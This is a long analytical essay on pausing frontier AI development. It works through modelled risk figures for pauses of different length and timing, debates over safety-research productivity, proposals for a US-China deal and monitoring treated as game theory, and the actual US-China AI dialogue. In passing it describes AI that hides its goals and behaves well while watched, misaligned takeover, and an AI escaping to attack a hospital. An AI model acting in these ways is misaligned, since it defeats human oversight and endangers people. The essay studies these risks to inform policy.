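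Gan chose the research productivity so that a year's pause would cut the risk to 40 per cent, so the result isn't evidence that a pause would do this. The starting risk is also higher than many people's estimates. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent, and that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent. If the full-speed risk were 25 per cent and research were equally productive, a year's pause would cut it to 10 per cent.

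The example is more useful for comparing ways to spend the year. The table applies Gan's formula to a 12-month pause, assuming the climb afterwards takes its usual 18 months.

| What happens during the year | Speed of learning | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody learns anything | 0 | 76% |
| All compute serves customers | 0.5 | 57% |
| Safety research gets its usual 5 per cent of compute | 1 | 40% |
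| Safety research also gets the compute of capability research | 2.16 | 15% |
| All compute goes to safety research | 2.74 | 9% |

Gan assumes that developers learn from studying the models in use, so some learning continues even when all compute serves customers. The rest of the learning grows with the square root of the compute used for safety, so twenty times as much compute speeds up learning less than threefold. Moving the research compute to safety still matters a great deal, because at the usual pace of safety research a pause would have to last about 27 months to bring the risk down to 15 per cent.

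In one exceptional case, a pause lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything from it. If the company uses the chips that accumulated during a one-year pause at the start to advance faster afterwards, the risk falls by almost 5 percentage points, because the company spends less time running each dangerous model along the way. But Gan assumes that a training step is no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If speed makes it more dangerous, which is the usual worry about compute overhang, the benefit could disappear.

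Using the time for safety may also make a pause harder to arrange. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes a plain halt from a broader scheme that also allows alignment research and approves further development when it is safe enough. He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, and he thinks the plain halt is easier to design. Under the broader scheme, countries that jointly evaluated new systems would probably have to share algorithms and other secrets, and the scheme might concentrate power. Yet if a halt can't hold for long, somebody will soon have to decide what research to allow and what development to approve.

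### Promising a risk limit and a deadline together

A government that slows AI down may want to promise that the danger will stay below some limit and that the delay won't let a rival catch up. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety work is. In Gan's example, the combined hazard from three companies must not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each company, and no level of capability must arrive more than 12 months late.

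If nobody had done any safety research, just running the last model of the climb would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the limit. Safety knowledge lowers hazard exponentially, so meeting the limit takes ln 57, or about 4.05, units of it. Even with all compute in safety research, knowledge grows by at most 0.236 units a month, so this takes at least 17.2 months. The government has 30 months, 18 for the climb and 12 for the delay. If research productivity is below 0.57 times Gan's fitted value (17.2/30), no policy can keep both promises.

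That minimum is too optimistic, because it leaves no compute for developing AI. Gan also describes a policy that would work, called "learn-then-replay". The company spends the first year entirely on safety research while its compute quadruples. It can then repeat the original 18-month climb with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the other seven eighths into safety research. This keeps both promises if research productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. The risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent at 0.69 times the fitted value and 2 per cent at the fitted value itself, compared with 75 per cent in the original full-speed example. But customers get nothing for 30 months. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the fitted value, Gan's results don't show whether some other policy would succeed.

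A limit on monthly risk can still allow a high total risk. A constant hazard of 0.0492 a month would add up to a 77 per cent risk over 30 months. Learn-then-replay has a much lower total risk only because its hazard stays well below the limit for most of the time and reaches it at the end.

A limit can even raise the risk if research is less productive than expected. At half the fitted productivity, a company that slows down whenever it reaches the limit needs 25 months of delay instead of 12. If racing would still carry a 75 per cent risk, the slower path then carries nearly 82 per cent, because a moderate danger that lasts long enough can add up to more than a severe one that ends soon. Moving compute to safety early lowers the risk more reliably. Gan tried ten versions of the model, with different assumptions about safety research and later danger, and a one-year pause that moved compute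 this way lowered the risk in all of them, by 21 to 68 percentage points. The effect of the limit ranged from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall.

### Whether safety research can be productive during a pause

In a 2023 debate that Alexander describes in *Pause For Thought*, Nora Belrose argued that alignment researchers need advanced models to experiment on. She thought the theoretical work done before such models existed, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, was wrong and had led the field into dead ends. A pause, she said, would restore similar conditions. Researchers could test their ideas only on models they already knew how to control, so no experiment could refute plausible mistakes. She also expected governments to require approval for safety research that might improve capabilities, which would slow that research.

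Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom got some things right and even described something like the direction that alignment research later took. The earlier period is also a poor test of a pause, because the field was tiny and had no chatbots to study. During a pause today, researchers could still study all the existing models. The few alignment researchers Alexander asked in 2023 said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4. *We're not ready*, an older post on pausing, likewise argues that people could learn a huge amount from the models of the time. In the discussion of *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a critic compares AI researchers to engineers who still can't ensure that turboprops are safe and have no real science of why they mostly stay in the air. The critic argues that such engineers have enough to study without jets.

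Belrose's argument was stronger when a pause would have frozen research at GPT-4. Models have since become capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying, which is partly why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down. But her argument still applies to dangers that appear only in stronger systems, such as an AI that behaves well until it can get away with behaving badly. Belrose took the good behaviour of chatbots as a sign that alignment was going well. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, among others, replied that an AI with hidden goals would also be nice to people who had power over it.

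The main reason to expect safety research to be more productive now is that AI can do part of it. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research very important because human researchers are too scarce and slow, though he adds that even AIs doing this research need time. Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than with earlier ones. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism but doesn't think it gives regulators a number they could rely on.

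Counting the experiments that AI researchers complete, or the benchmarks on which they beat humans, wouldn't give that number. Ten times as many experiments might lower the hazard only slightly if most were easy or if people couldn't check the results. Tests with known answers can show that an AI does good alignment research where people can grade it, but much of the danger is in areas where they can't. A measure of safety productivity would have to connect the research to how often stronger models fail, and it would be too dangerous to let catastrophic failures happen in order to count them.

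The knowledge also has to remain useful as AI improves. If half of it didn't, learn-then-replay would need research to be 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value, instead of 0.69 times. Some safety research also makes AI more capable. If a fifth of the compute for safety research had that effect, a one-year pause with extra safety research would lower the risk by 49 percentage points instead of 55.

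### An early pause or a late one

Alexander described a "surgical pause" that would come just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the best models to study. It would last almost as long as the lead over less careful rivals, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of just under two years. Alexander was willing to consider such a pause, but he recognised that people might not know when AI was about to become dangerous or how large their lead was.

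The case for waiting to pause is stronger if AI will soon do much of the safety research. If AI makes that research ten times as productive, people could learn as much from a one-month pause then as from a ten-month pause now. But more capable AI is also more dangerous to run during the pause, and a late pause can't undo risks people have already taken.

Gan weighs these effects with a simple expression. If the company later repeats the same climb, a short pause lowers cumulative hazard by about

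mA − w

for each month it lasts. Here m is the monthly gain in safety knowledge, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of running the current model while waiting. At the start of the climb, A is large and w is tiny. Near the end, little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the current model is already dangerous. If research compute moves to safety, the value of a month falls from 0.255 at the start to zero at month 16.7. A pause that starts later raises the risk. The break-even comes at month 15.9 with the usual amount of safety research, and at month 14.8 if all compute serves customers.

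These dates assume that research is equally productive throughout. The table adds a case where AI makes safety research ten times as productive by month 15, about halfway up the scale of capability. The tenfold gain is illustrative. In every case, research compute moves to safety during the pause, and the full-speed risk is 75 per cent.

| Length of pause | Pause at the start | Pause at month 15, same productivity | Pause at month 15, ten times the productivity |
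|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 68% | 72% | 41% |
| 12 months | 15% | 50% | 31% |

If people can pause for only a month, it is much better to wait until AI can help with the research. If they can pause for a year, they should start early, because a year of research removes most of the later hazard even without AI's help, and a late pause does nothing to reduce the danger in the first 15 months. A pause of about seven months works almost equally well at either time. So the disagreement over when to pause is partly about how long a pause people can get.

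In Gan's own test, productivity triples over the climb, but a year-long pause still works best at the start unless much of the early knowledge also becomes useless. If half of it does, the best time to start the pause is month 9, though waiting until then lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points more than pausing immediately.

A government that plans a late pause can also easily miss the right time for it, because the second half of the climb takes only three months. If it aimed for month 15 and acted two months late, it would already have passed the break-even date at ordinary productivity.

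An early pause could make a later one easier, because inspectors and a precedent would already exist, though advocates of waiting sometimes assume that the public and governments will tolerate only one. Researchers might also use the early pause to make the next AI systems more trustworthy helpers, particularly in fields such as philosophy, where progress is hard to check. But if the pause seemed to achieve nothing useful, people might be less willing to stop again. A pause soon after the release of GPT-4 could well have had that result.

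Waiting may also make agreement harder. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, accepts that stopping as soon as possible would be hard but thinks stopping once AI reaches human level would be harder. By then companies would probably earn more from AI, governments would depend on it more, and recursive self-improvement might leave little time to negotiate. Carlsmith especially emphasizes "building the brakes", or creating the ability to stop if the evidence of danger becomes stronger. Both sides have reason to want this, since a government needs that ability to stop at the best moment, whenever that is.

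### Who manages the pause

In a late pause, AI would do most of the safety research. The results would depend on which models people trusted to do it and how well they understood the models' work. Some people therefore think good management matters more than the length of the pause, and would prefer one year under a careful safety researcher to three under an average company head.

Suppose an older model makes safety research 10 times as fast and carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, while a newer one makes it 30 times as fast and carries a risk of 1 per cent a year. Research that would take people 30 years would take three years with the older model, adding about 0.3 per cent of risk, and one year with the newer model, adding 1 per cent. The older model is safer if the pause can last three years, but in a one-year pause it would leave two thirds of the work undone. A good manager would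 also look for ways to make trusted models better at research without making them more dangerous, and would protect the results from theft, since a thief who used them to race ahead could force the pause to end.

This argument is weak if alignment is so hard that no manager could solve it in one year or three. In that case, a pause is valuable mostly for the years it adds, and three years are worth three times as much as one. The argument also depends on AI becoming very useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Models' rapid improvement at programming and mathematics is some evidence that this will happen, but the attack on Hugging Face suggests that useful and dangerous abilities may arrive together.

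### When the danger continues after the climb

In the main results, Gan counts danger only until AI beats top experts at nearly everything, and assumes that the danger then ends, for example because an AI still under human control helps to align its successors. Someone who fears only the transition can accept this assumption, but not someone who is pessimistic about the long term.

Gan also tries two versions in which the danger continues after the climb, keeping the total risk at full speed at 75 per cent. A one-year pause with extra safety research lowers the risk by about 54 or 55 percentage points, much as before. The risk limit helps more than it did when the danger ended with the climb. If the hazard of the final model carries over in full, the limit lowers the risk by 52 points instead of 10.5, because knowledge gained late protects the whole period after the climb.

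In both versions, however, safety research continues and the hazard keeps falling. At the fitted productivity, the hazard halves about every eight months, so most of the danger passes within a few years. Long-term pessimists expect a much more persistent danger, such as competition that never ends or institutions that no longer need people.

The formula for expected years of human control is E = d + p/r. At full speed, the chance p of getting through the climb is 0.25, and after the one-year pause it is 0.6. If the later hazard r is 2 per cent a year, the pause raises the expected period of control from 12.5 years to 31, though people still lose control eventually. If the knowledge gained during the pause also multiplied r by 0.356, to about 0.7 per cent a year, the expected period would be about 85 years.

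How much better alignment would help depends on why people lose control. It would help if the later danger came from AI systems that disobeyed. It would help much less if a state stopped needing its citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, because perfectly obedient AI could bring that about. Better alignment might even raise r, since officials and companies would hand more decisions to systems they trusted.

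### Work that might lower long-run risk

Alignment research, testing and security mainly improve the chance of getting through the transition. Institutions that keep AI-run companies and governments answerable to people might lower the risk afterwards. Philosophical work might also lower it, by working out which values to build into systems that nobody could later change, or how to decide such questions fairly.

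Human enhancement is a more distant possibility. Smarter people might design better institutions and have less need to defer to AI. Genetic enhancement is the only technology besides AI that Alexander knows of that could change humanity's prospects so radically, though he thinks it would be even easier to ban than AI. Enhanced children would take about 20 years to grow up, so the pause would have to be much longer than any company or country is likely to manage alone.

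Nobody has estimated how quickly such work would lower long-run risk. If each year of it cut r by a tenth, which is only a guess, a one-year pause would lower r from 2 to 1.8 per cent and raise the expected period of control from 31 years to 34. Cutting r to about a third of its starting value would take ten years, since 0.9^10 is 0.35. Long-term pessimists therefore have a reason to want far longer pauses than people who worry mainly about alignment do. *We're not ready* considers it plausible that the world should spend decades or more paused or making small advances with pauses between them.

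### Pausing for the problems that remain after alignment

Dickens argues in *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* that solving alignment would still leave many ways to ruin the future. He lists eight problems, including misuse, gradual disempowerment, coups, permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and moral error. He thinks that leaving even one unsolved could be catastrophic. Work on a single problem therefore achieves less than it seems to, while a pause gives people more time to work on all of them.

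Suppose there are eight independent problems, each with an 80 per cent chance of being solved in time. The chance of solving them all is 0.8^8, or 17 per cent. Guaranteeing a solution to one raises this only to 21 per cent, but a pause that raises every chance to 90 per cent brings it to 43 per cent. The case for a pause is weaker if the problems are connected, because one good institution might prevent misuse, coups and gradual disempowerment. The calculation also assumes that people would use the pause to work on all eight. In *We won’t solve non-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens notes that AI companies mostly ignore the non-alignment problems, and a pause devoted entirely to alignment might make no progress on them.

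Dickens thinks the alternative, building an aligned superintelligence and letting it solve the rest, fails whichever way people build it. If they set its values in advance, they have to settle the moral questions first. If they make it *corrigible*, meaning that it obeys its operators and lets them change its goals, whoever controls it could take over the world.

One reply in the discussion of his essay is that an AI could refuse to help with any seizure of power but let society change its values through a legitimate process in which many groups have to agree. Dickens answers that the refusal is itself a fixed value, which people would have to specify correctly before they could test the consequences. Specifying one rule correctly is difficult, but it is a smaller task than settling all of ethics. People would also have to agree on what counts as a legitimate process, which is partly institutional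 work that a pause could give them time to do.

Another reply is that an AI that shared someone's values would solve every problem on the list as that person wished. That would leave a political struggle over whose values it had, like an election with enormous stakes. Dickens accepts much of this but expects power-hungry people to win. A superintelligence might also be brilliant at science but poor at philosophy, because developers can check a proof or a program much more easily than a moral argument.

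A compromise is to build AI of roughly human ability, use it to work on these problems, and stop before superintelligence. Dickens takes this plan seriously, but it still requires a pause, at a time when stopping even slightly late could be disastrous. He also expects AI to be worse at philosophy than at AI research, so the human-level AI might build more capable AI before it had solved the problems.

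Dickens doubts that the world can achieve a pause and is not sure that a pause would help, but he doubts the alternatives more. He notes that most people care little about the welfare of AI systems or wild animals, so another decade of human deliberation might bring no progress on those questions. An aligned superintelligence might handle them better than people would.

His case is stronger for gradual disempowerment, which many people would want to prevent for their own sake. During a pause, AI can't replace them in roles that need more capable systems than those that already exist, so they keep some of the leverage they need to demand new institutions. But existing AI would continue to spread through companies and governments, so a pause on training stronger models would only slow the loss of leverage.

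## Whether an international deal lasts, and how it ends

A pause of several years would need an agreement between the United States and China, because a country that stops alone is eventually overtaken. Each would want to know that the other was complying. A pessimist about the long run will also ask how the agreement ends and whether the race then starts again.

### Three proposals

The most detailed plan is Plan A, a scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In this scenario, the two governments reach an agreement in 2029, let AI advance to the level of top human experts by 2035, and pause there until 2040. Superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal, so the deal delays it by about ten years.

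In the deal described in *A short summary of AI 2040*, both countries declare their computing infrastructure, and the whole world halts new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a system called Total Research Transparency. Frontier companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but they keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private so that covert projects can't run copies. If one government dislikes a line of research, the two can discuss it and perhaps ban it.

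According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, even during the slowdown the economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work, with a "Citizen's Dividend" supporting the rest. In the epilogue, people hand control to the AIs once they are certain the AIs are fully aligned.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a much stricter deal. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Several well-known models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The deal would also ban research that leads towards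 superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, but people could keep using existing AI. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a deal between the United States and China alone would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. They therefore propose including nearly every country, offering access to AI infrastructure, threatening sanctions, and disrupting dangerous projects if necessary.

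The "hardwired pause", proposed in October 2026, would replace chips that can both train and run AI models with chips that can only run them, for about ten years. A country that wanted to cheat would have to hide old training chips or make new ones, and chip factories are hard to conceal.

| | Plan A | Agreement against premature superintelligence | Hardwired pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | The race from 2029, and frontier development from 2035 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Training that needs the replaced chips |
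| For how long | Five years, with an effective delay of about ten | Until it is safe to continue, perhaps decades | About ten years |
| Who checks | Inspectors who count chips and audit data centres, plus outsiders who read the published research | A technical body, and the two powers' own intelligence services | Somebody would have to check old chips and chip factories |
| What ends it | A planned restart | A judgement that development is safe | The end of the period, once countries make training chips again |
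| The world afterwards | Joint rules, then a handover to aligned AI | Superintelligence that people know how to align | Little settled in advance, with ten years of new ideas waiting to be tried |

### Why each side would agree, and why each might cheat

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan asks when two rivals would keep such a deal voluntarily. The rivals are the leader and the follower from his catch-up example, who start the climb six months apart.

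Both countries have a lot to gain from a pause. In his scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if both race. It falls to 27 per cent if both pause for a year and use the time for safety research, and to 7 per cent if they pause for two years. These figures assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from both. If it doesn't, the risk after a two-year pause is 79 per cent.

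To study the temptation to cheat, Gan assigns values to the possible outcomes. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one of them breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both countries pause, each therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

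| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

If nobody is checking, a pause between two countries is a standard prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. If the rival pauses, advancing gives a country 3.2 instead of 2.5, and if the rival advances, it gives 1.0 instead of 0.6. So both race and end up worse off than if they had paused.

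Monitoring can change that. Suppose inspectors discover secret programmes at a rate of m a month. The response window, w, is the time the other country has to act before the cheat gains its advantage. The chance of a discovery in time is 1 − e^(−mw). After a discovery the rival restarts, and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of an open race. The threat to restart is believable because racing is better than waiting while the other side advances. Cheating doesn't pay if

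(1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5.

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. If the window is 12 months, inspectors need a rate of 0.032 discoveries a month.

That is a low standard, because monitoring that meets it catches a secret programme in time in only 32 per cent of cases. This is enough to make cheating a bad bet, but a government might want better odds when its survival is at stake. Reducing a cheat's chance of success from 68 to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring. That would reduce each country's payoff by about 5.2, in the same units, which is more than the whole gain of 1.5 from cooperation.

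### Why the response window shrinks

A country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. In the example, each country gains 1.5 and monitoring costs it 27 times the number of discoveries a month, so the highest rate it will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, the response window has to be at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months, to deter cheating.

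At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had halted. If both countries keep to the agreement, the gap between their best models stays the same, but both go on installing chips, so a secret programme that starts later would catch up faster. It would need 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two years. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but it would cost more than the agreement is worth to the countries paying for it.

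The table gives the last month in which the two countries would still cooperate under each set of terms. These are scenario results, not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

| Terms | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
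| A country needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps an agreement last by making the pause safer, and so more valuable to keep. In Gan's example, it lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. The agreement can then survive with a response window of 5.4 months. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of 3.4 months would be enough. The limit in that case is 31.8 months because the pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 development would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

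The dates depend heavily on the values Gan chose, and he says there is no evidence to guide some of them. When he replaces the catastrophe risks in the game with those of his own scenario, where a race carries an 80 per cent risk, a country would at first rather stay behind than join the race. Its threat to restart therefore isn't believable, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. As safety research makes a race more survivable, the agreement can be sustained from month 6.1, but only until month 10.4. If the risk from full-speed development is 25 per cent instead of 75, countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost at once.

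He also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a strategic defeat. In his scenario, a follower that cheated throughout a three-year pause would pass the halted leader, but the leader would still finish first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. No amount of monitoring guarantees cooperation, since two countries that expect each other to race will both race. The finding that growing compute shortens the window is therefore much firmer than any of the dates.

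### What a five-year pause would need

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, more than three times the 18.9 months in Gan's main example. Extending his calculation to 60 months gives a rough idea of what would have to change.

Much cheaper monitoring would be enough to keep the agreement in place until near the end of a five-year pause. By then, a cheat would need only about 1.2 months to catch up, so monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what it does in the main example.

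Inspectors could also limit the size of a secret programme. Gan assumes the cheating country can use its whole research programme, but if inspectors had counted its chips, it could probably hide only a fraction of them. In his model, research with a quarter of the compute is half as fast, which sets the cheating country back by a year's growth in research capacity. Limiting secret work to a quarter of the follower's compute therefore keeps the agreement supportable for 12 more months. A limit of a tenth keeps it supportable until about month 39, and a limit of about 2 per cent keeps it supportable for the whole five years.

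The third possibility is to stop adding compute. If research capacity didn't grow during the pause, the window wouldn't shrink, and the agreement would remain supportable for as long as the countries valued it as they did at the start. Plan A instead builds more data centres to speed up alignment research. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, thinks this is a good idea only if scaling up quickly has large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what the data centres do, and the countries can reliably destroy them if the deal fails. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who worked on the scenario for months preferred a version that restricts the supply of compute and lets algorithms improve slowly. He thought this could buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. A hardwired pause would also make the window shrink more slowly, because new chips couldn't train models. But they could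 still run AI researchers, so a secret programme would gain something from them.

Plan A also pauses at a much higher level of capability than Gan's example does. On the scenario's default path, only two months separate AI that beats top experts from superintelligence, so a secret programme with enough compute might need very little time to do something irreversible. Transparency could make cooperation end even sooner by making the two countries more alike. If they had equal capability and compute, and a lead of 12 months' progress were decisive, cooperation in the main example would end at month 12.4. But published research would make it easier to notice if a country's best scientists had stopped publishing.

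China might readily sign a deal that preserved a large American lead, but it might have less reason to keep that deal than a more equal one. The AI Futures Project expects China to accept a deal because it is behind and has the most to fear from an American victory. In Gan's game, however, a follower that expects a smaller share of control gains less from keeping the agreement. The last date at which the agreement can be supported falls from month 18.9 to month 10.8 if the leader would have 55 per cent of the control instead of half, and to month 2.9 if it would have 60 per cent.

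### Whether the race resumes

A deal can end on a fixed date, after a safety test, by a vote or by collapse, and how it ends affects how the race resumes.

If a pause has a fixed end date, the race resumes on that date unless another arrangement is in place by then. Companies know when to have their chips and ideas ready. A fixed date does reduce cheating near the end, because a country gains little by starting secretly a few weeks before everyone else. Plan A ends its halt on a planned date but keeps the joint rules, so its restart is not supposed to be a race. After a hardwired pause, countries would first have to manufacture training chips, which would slow the restart, although they might begin building the factories before the ten years were over.

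A safety test seems the more sensible condition, since the point of waiting is to make AI safe. But assessors make mistakes, and a long pause gives them many chances to approve a dangerous design. If such a design has a 5 per cent chance of passing each year's test, and the tests are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once in 20 years. Requiring several passes in a row would help, although every test could miss the same flaw.

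What the test measures also matters to the long-term pessimist. Scher and colleagues mainly want to prevent misaligned AI from taking over. They note that a halt would also reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment, but those dangers return when the halt ends. If superintelligence passes the test because it reliably obeys its operators, states and companies can resume the race with obedient systems. A test for gradual disempowerment would have to examine institutions as well as AI. It might check, for instance, whether citizens could still remove a government whose army and civil service were automated.

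How long a deal is likely to last depends partly on whether one party can end it alone. Suppose that each of two powers has a 10 per cent chance of wanting to leave each year, independently of the other. If either can end the deal, it has a 12 per cent chance of lasting ten years. If both must agree to end it, the chance is 90 per cent. In practice a great power can usually walk out whatever the rules are, so 90 per cent is too optimistic. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement run by an executive council, with the United States and China as its first members. They deliberately keep the number of parties needed to change the terms small, which makes the agreement easier to adjust but also easier for two governments to abandon if both come to prefer racing. A joint vote to end the deal could at least include rules for what comes next, whereas one side leaving alone would probably restart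 the race.

The worst way for a deal to end is collapse, because the race would resume without a plan, possibly during the dispute that ended the deal. The AI Futures Project expects a deal to collapse eventually. The passages quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040* give the example of the START nuclear arms treaties, which collapsed after thirty years. The group thinks a complete halt, which it calls Plan S, "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". This is its main reason for preferring to make progress while the deal holds. It has some sympathy for Plan S and says people should choose it if they think a deal would be stable and stronger AI wouldn't help much with safety.

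Plan A tries to make a collapse less dangerous by placing China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips before the other could seize them. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this ignores the host countries' own interests and that making the data centres vulnerable doesn't necessarily produce stability. A country that expected the deal to fail might move against the other's data centres first. The published algorithms would also survive the destruction of the chips, so whoever rebuilt fastest could resume the race from a more advanced point.

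Even a deal that is likely to collapse can add a lot of time. If a complete halt had a 50% chance of surviving each decade, it would last about 14 years on average, compared with the ten years that Plan A adds. Someone optimistic about the long run might still choose Plan A, since those ten years are supposed to end with aligned superintelligence.

A long-term pessimist has a reason to choose differently, because the formula E = d + p/r counts nothing after people give up control. If Plan A succeeds completely and ends in the handover its epilogue describes, it is worth the ten years of delay plus however long people wait before handing over. On this measure, a halt that collapses after 14 years can be worth more, even if people lose the race that follows. Anyone who thinks aligned AI would preserve what matters will reject the measure. But the pessimist's objection to Plan A doesn't depend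 entirely on the epilogue. About five years before the restart, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work and the rest live on a dividend, so most people have already lost the leverage that their labour gave them.

One Plan A author gives a partial answer in the discussion of *AI 2040*. People would have many years with AI of roughly human ability, and he hopes they would use that time to work out the harder philosophical questions before any handover. He also concedes that making AI philosophically competent may be very difficult and that the group should have thought about it more carefully. People might also use the extra years to design institutions, though their bargaining power would be falling as they did so.

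### A pause that never ends

Some critics fear that a pause would last too long. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that it might become indefinite, or that governments might need oppressive measures to enforce it. A pause could plausibly become indefinite without anyone planning it. An official who ends it too early may be blamed for a catastrophe, while nobody can identify the people who would have benefited from AI that was never built. The pause would also continue indefinitely if ending it required developers to prove that superintelligence is safe and no proof was ever good enough.

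Enforcement would get harder over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues' draft can leave small training runs alone because frontier training currently needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. If the compute requirement halved every year, to take an illustrative rate, then after seven years a run of less than 10^22 operations could produce what takes 10^24 today. That run would need no approval under the draft's present limits. The coalition would have to lower the limits and inspect far more computers, or stop people from improving the algorithms.

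Stopping research means restricting what researchers may tell each other. Scher and colleagues would enforce their restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. They accept that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the risk is smaller than on the current path. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to go much further and make it illegal to found an AI laboratory, pay an AI researcher or train to become one. The reply was that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese researchers with security clearances discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence and kept it from everyone else. Each government could then use the method secretly, and the deal would be no more stable than before.

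The most likely reply to the worry about a permanent ban is that treaties more often end too soon than last forever. A deal could also expire automatically unless both governments renewed it, but this would make an early end more likely. The two worries can't both be fully addressed, because stronger enforcement prevents collapse but also makes a permanent ban easier to sustain, while easy exits do the reverse.

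How much weight the fear of permanence deserves depends on how dangerous AI is without a pause. Let p be the chance of a good transition without one, q the chance after a pause that ends, and x the chance that the pause never ends. Even if a permanent pause were worth nothing at all, pausing would still raise the chance of a good transition as long as

x < 1 − p/q.

In Gan's earlier example of a company's year-long pause, p was 25 per cent and q was 60 per cent, so a pause is worthwhile unless it has more than a 58 per cent chance of becoming permanent. For someone who thinks the transition is 90 per cent safe without a pause and 95 per cent safe with one, the limit is about 5 per cent. Near-term optimists and pessimists can therefore agree about how governments behave and still disagree about whether the risk of a permanent pause is acceptable.

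A permanent pause would still have some value, since people would be alive and in charge. Mowshowitz and others who see no good way to keep control of superintelligence might consider it the best available outcome. But if enforcing it meant giving a few governments permanent power over research and computing, most humans could end up with no control anyway.

### What the United States and China have agreed

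The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said they had held their first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) refers to AI throughout. The next exchange was due in November.

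InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announced channel had no starting date and that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what information they would share. In a speech reported in November by Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as being set up. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place.

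Trump and Xi met again that month in China. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that during the same period his administration tightened scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips.

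Nothing announced so far limits training, counts chips or lets either side inspect the other's data centres, so the talks produce no effective delay by themselves. The incident channel would be useful if an AI system escaped and attacked a hospital in the other country, but it wouldn't reveal a secret advance, because a cheating government would not report itself. The channel might still build some of the trust and routine contact a larger deal would need.

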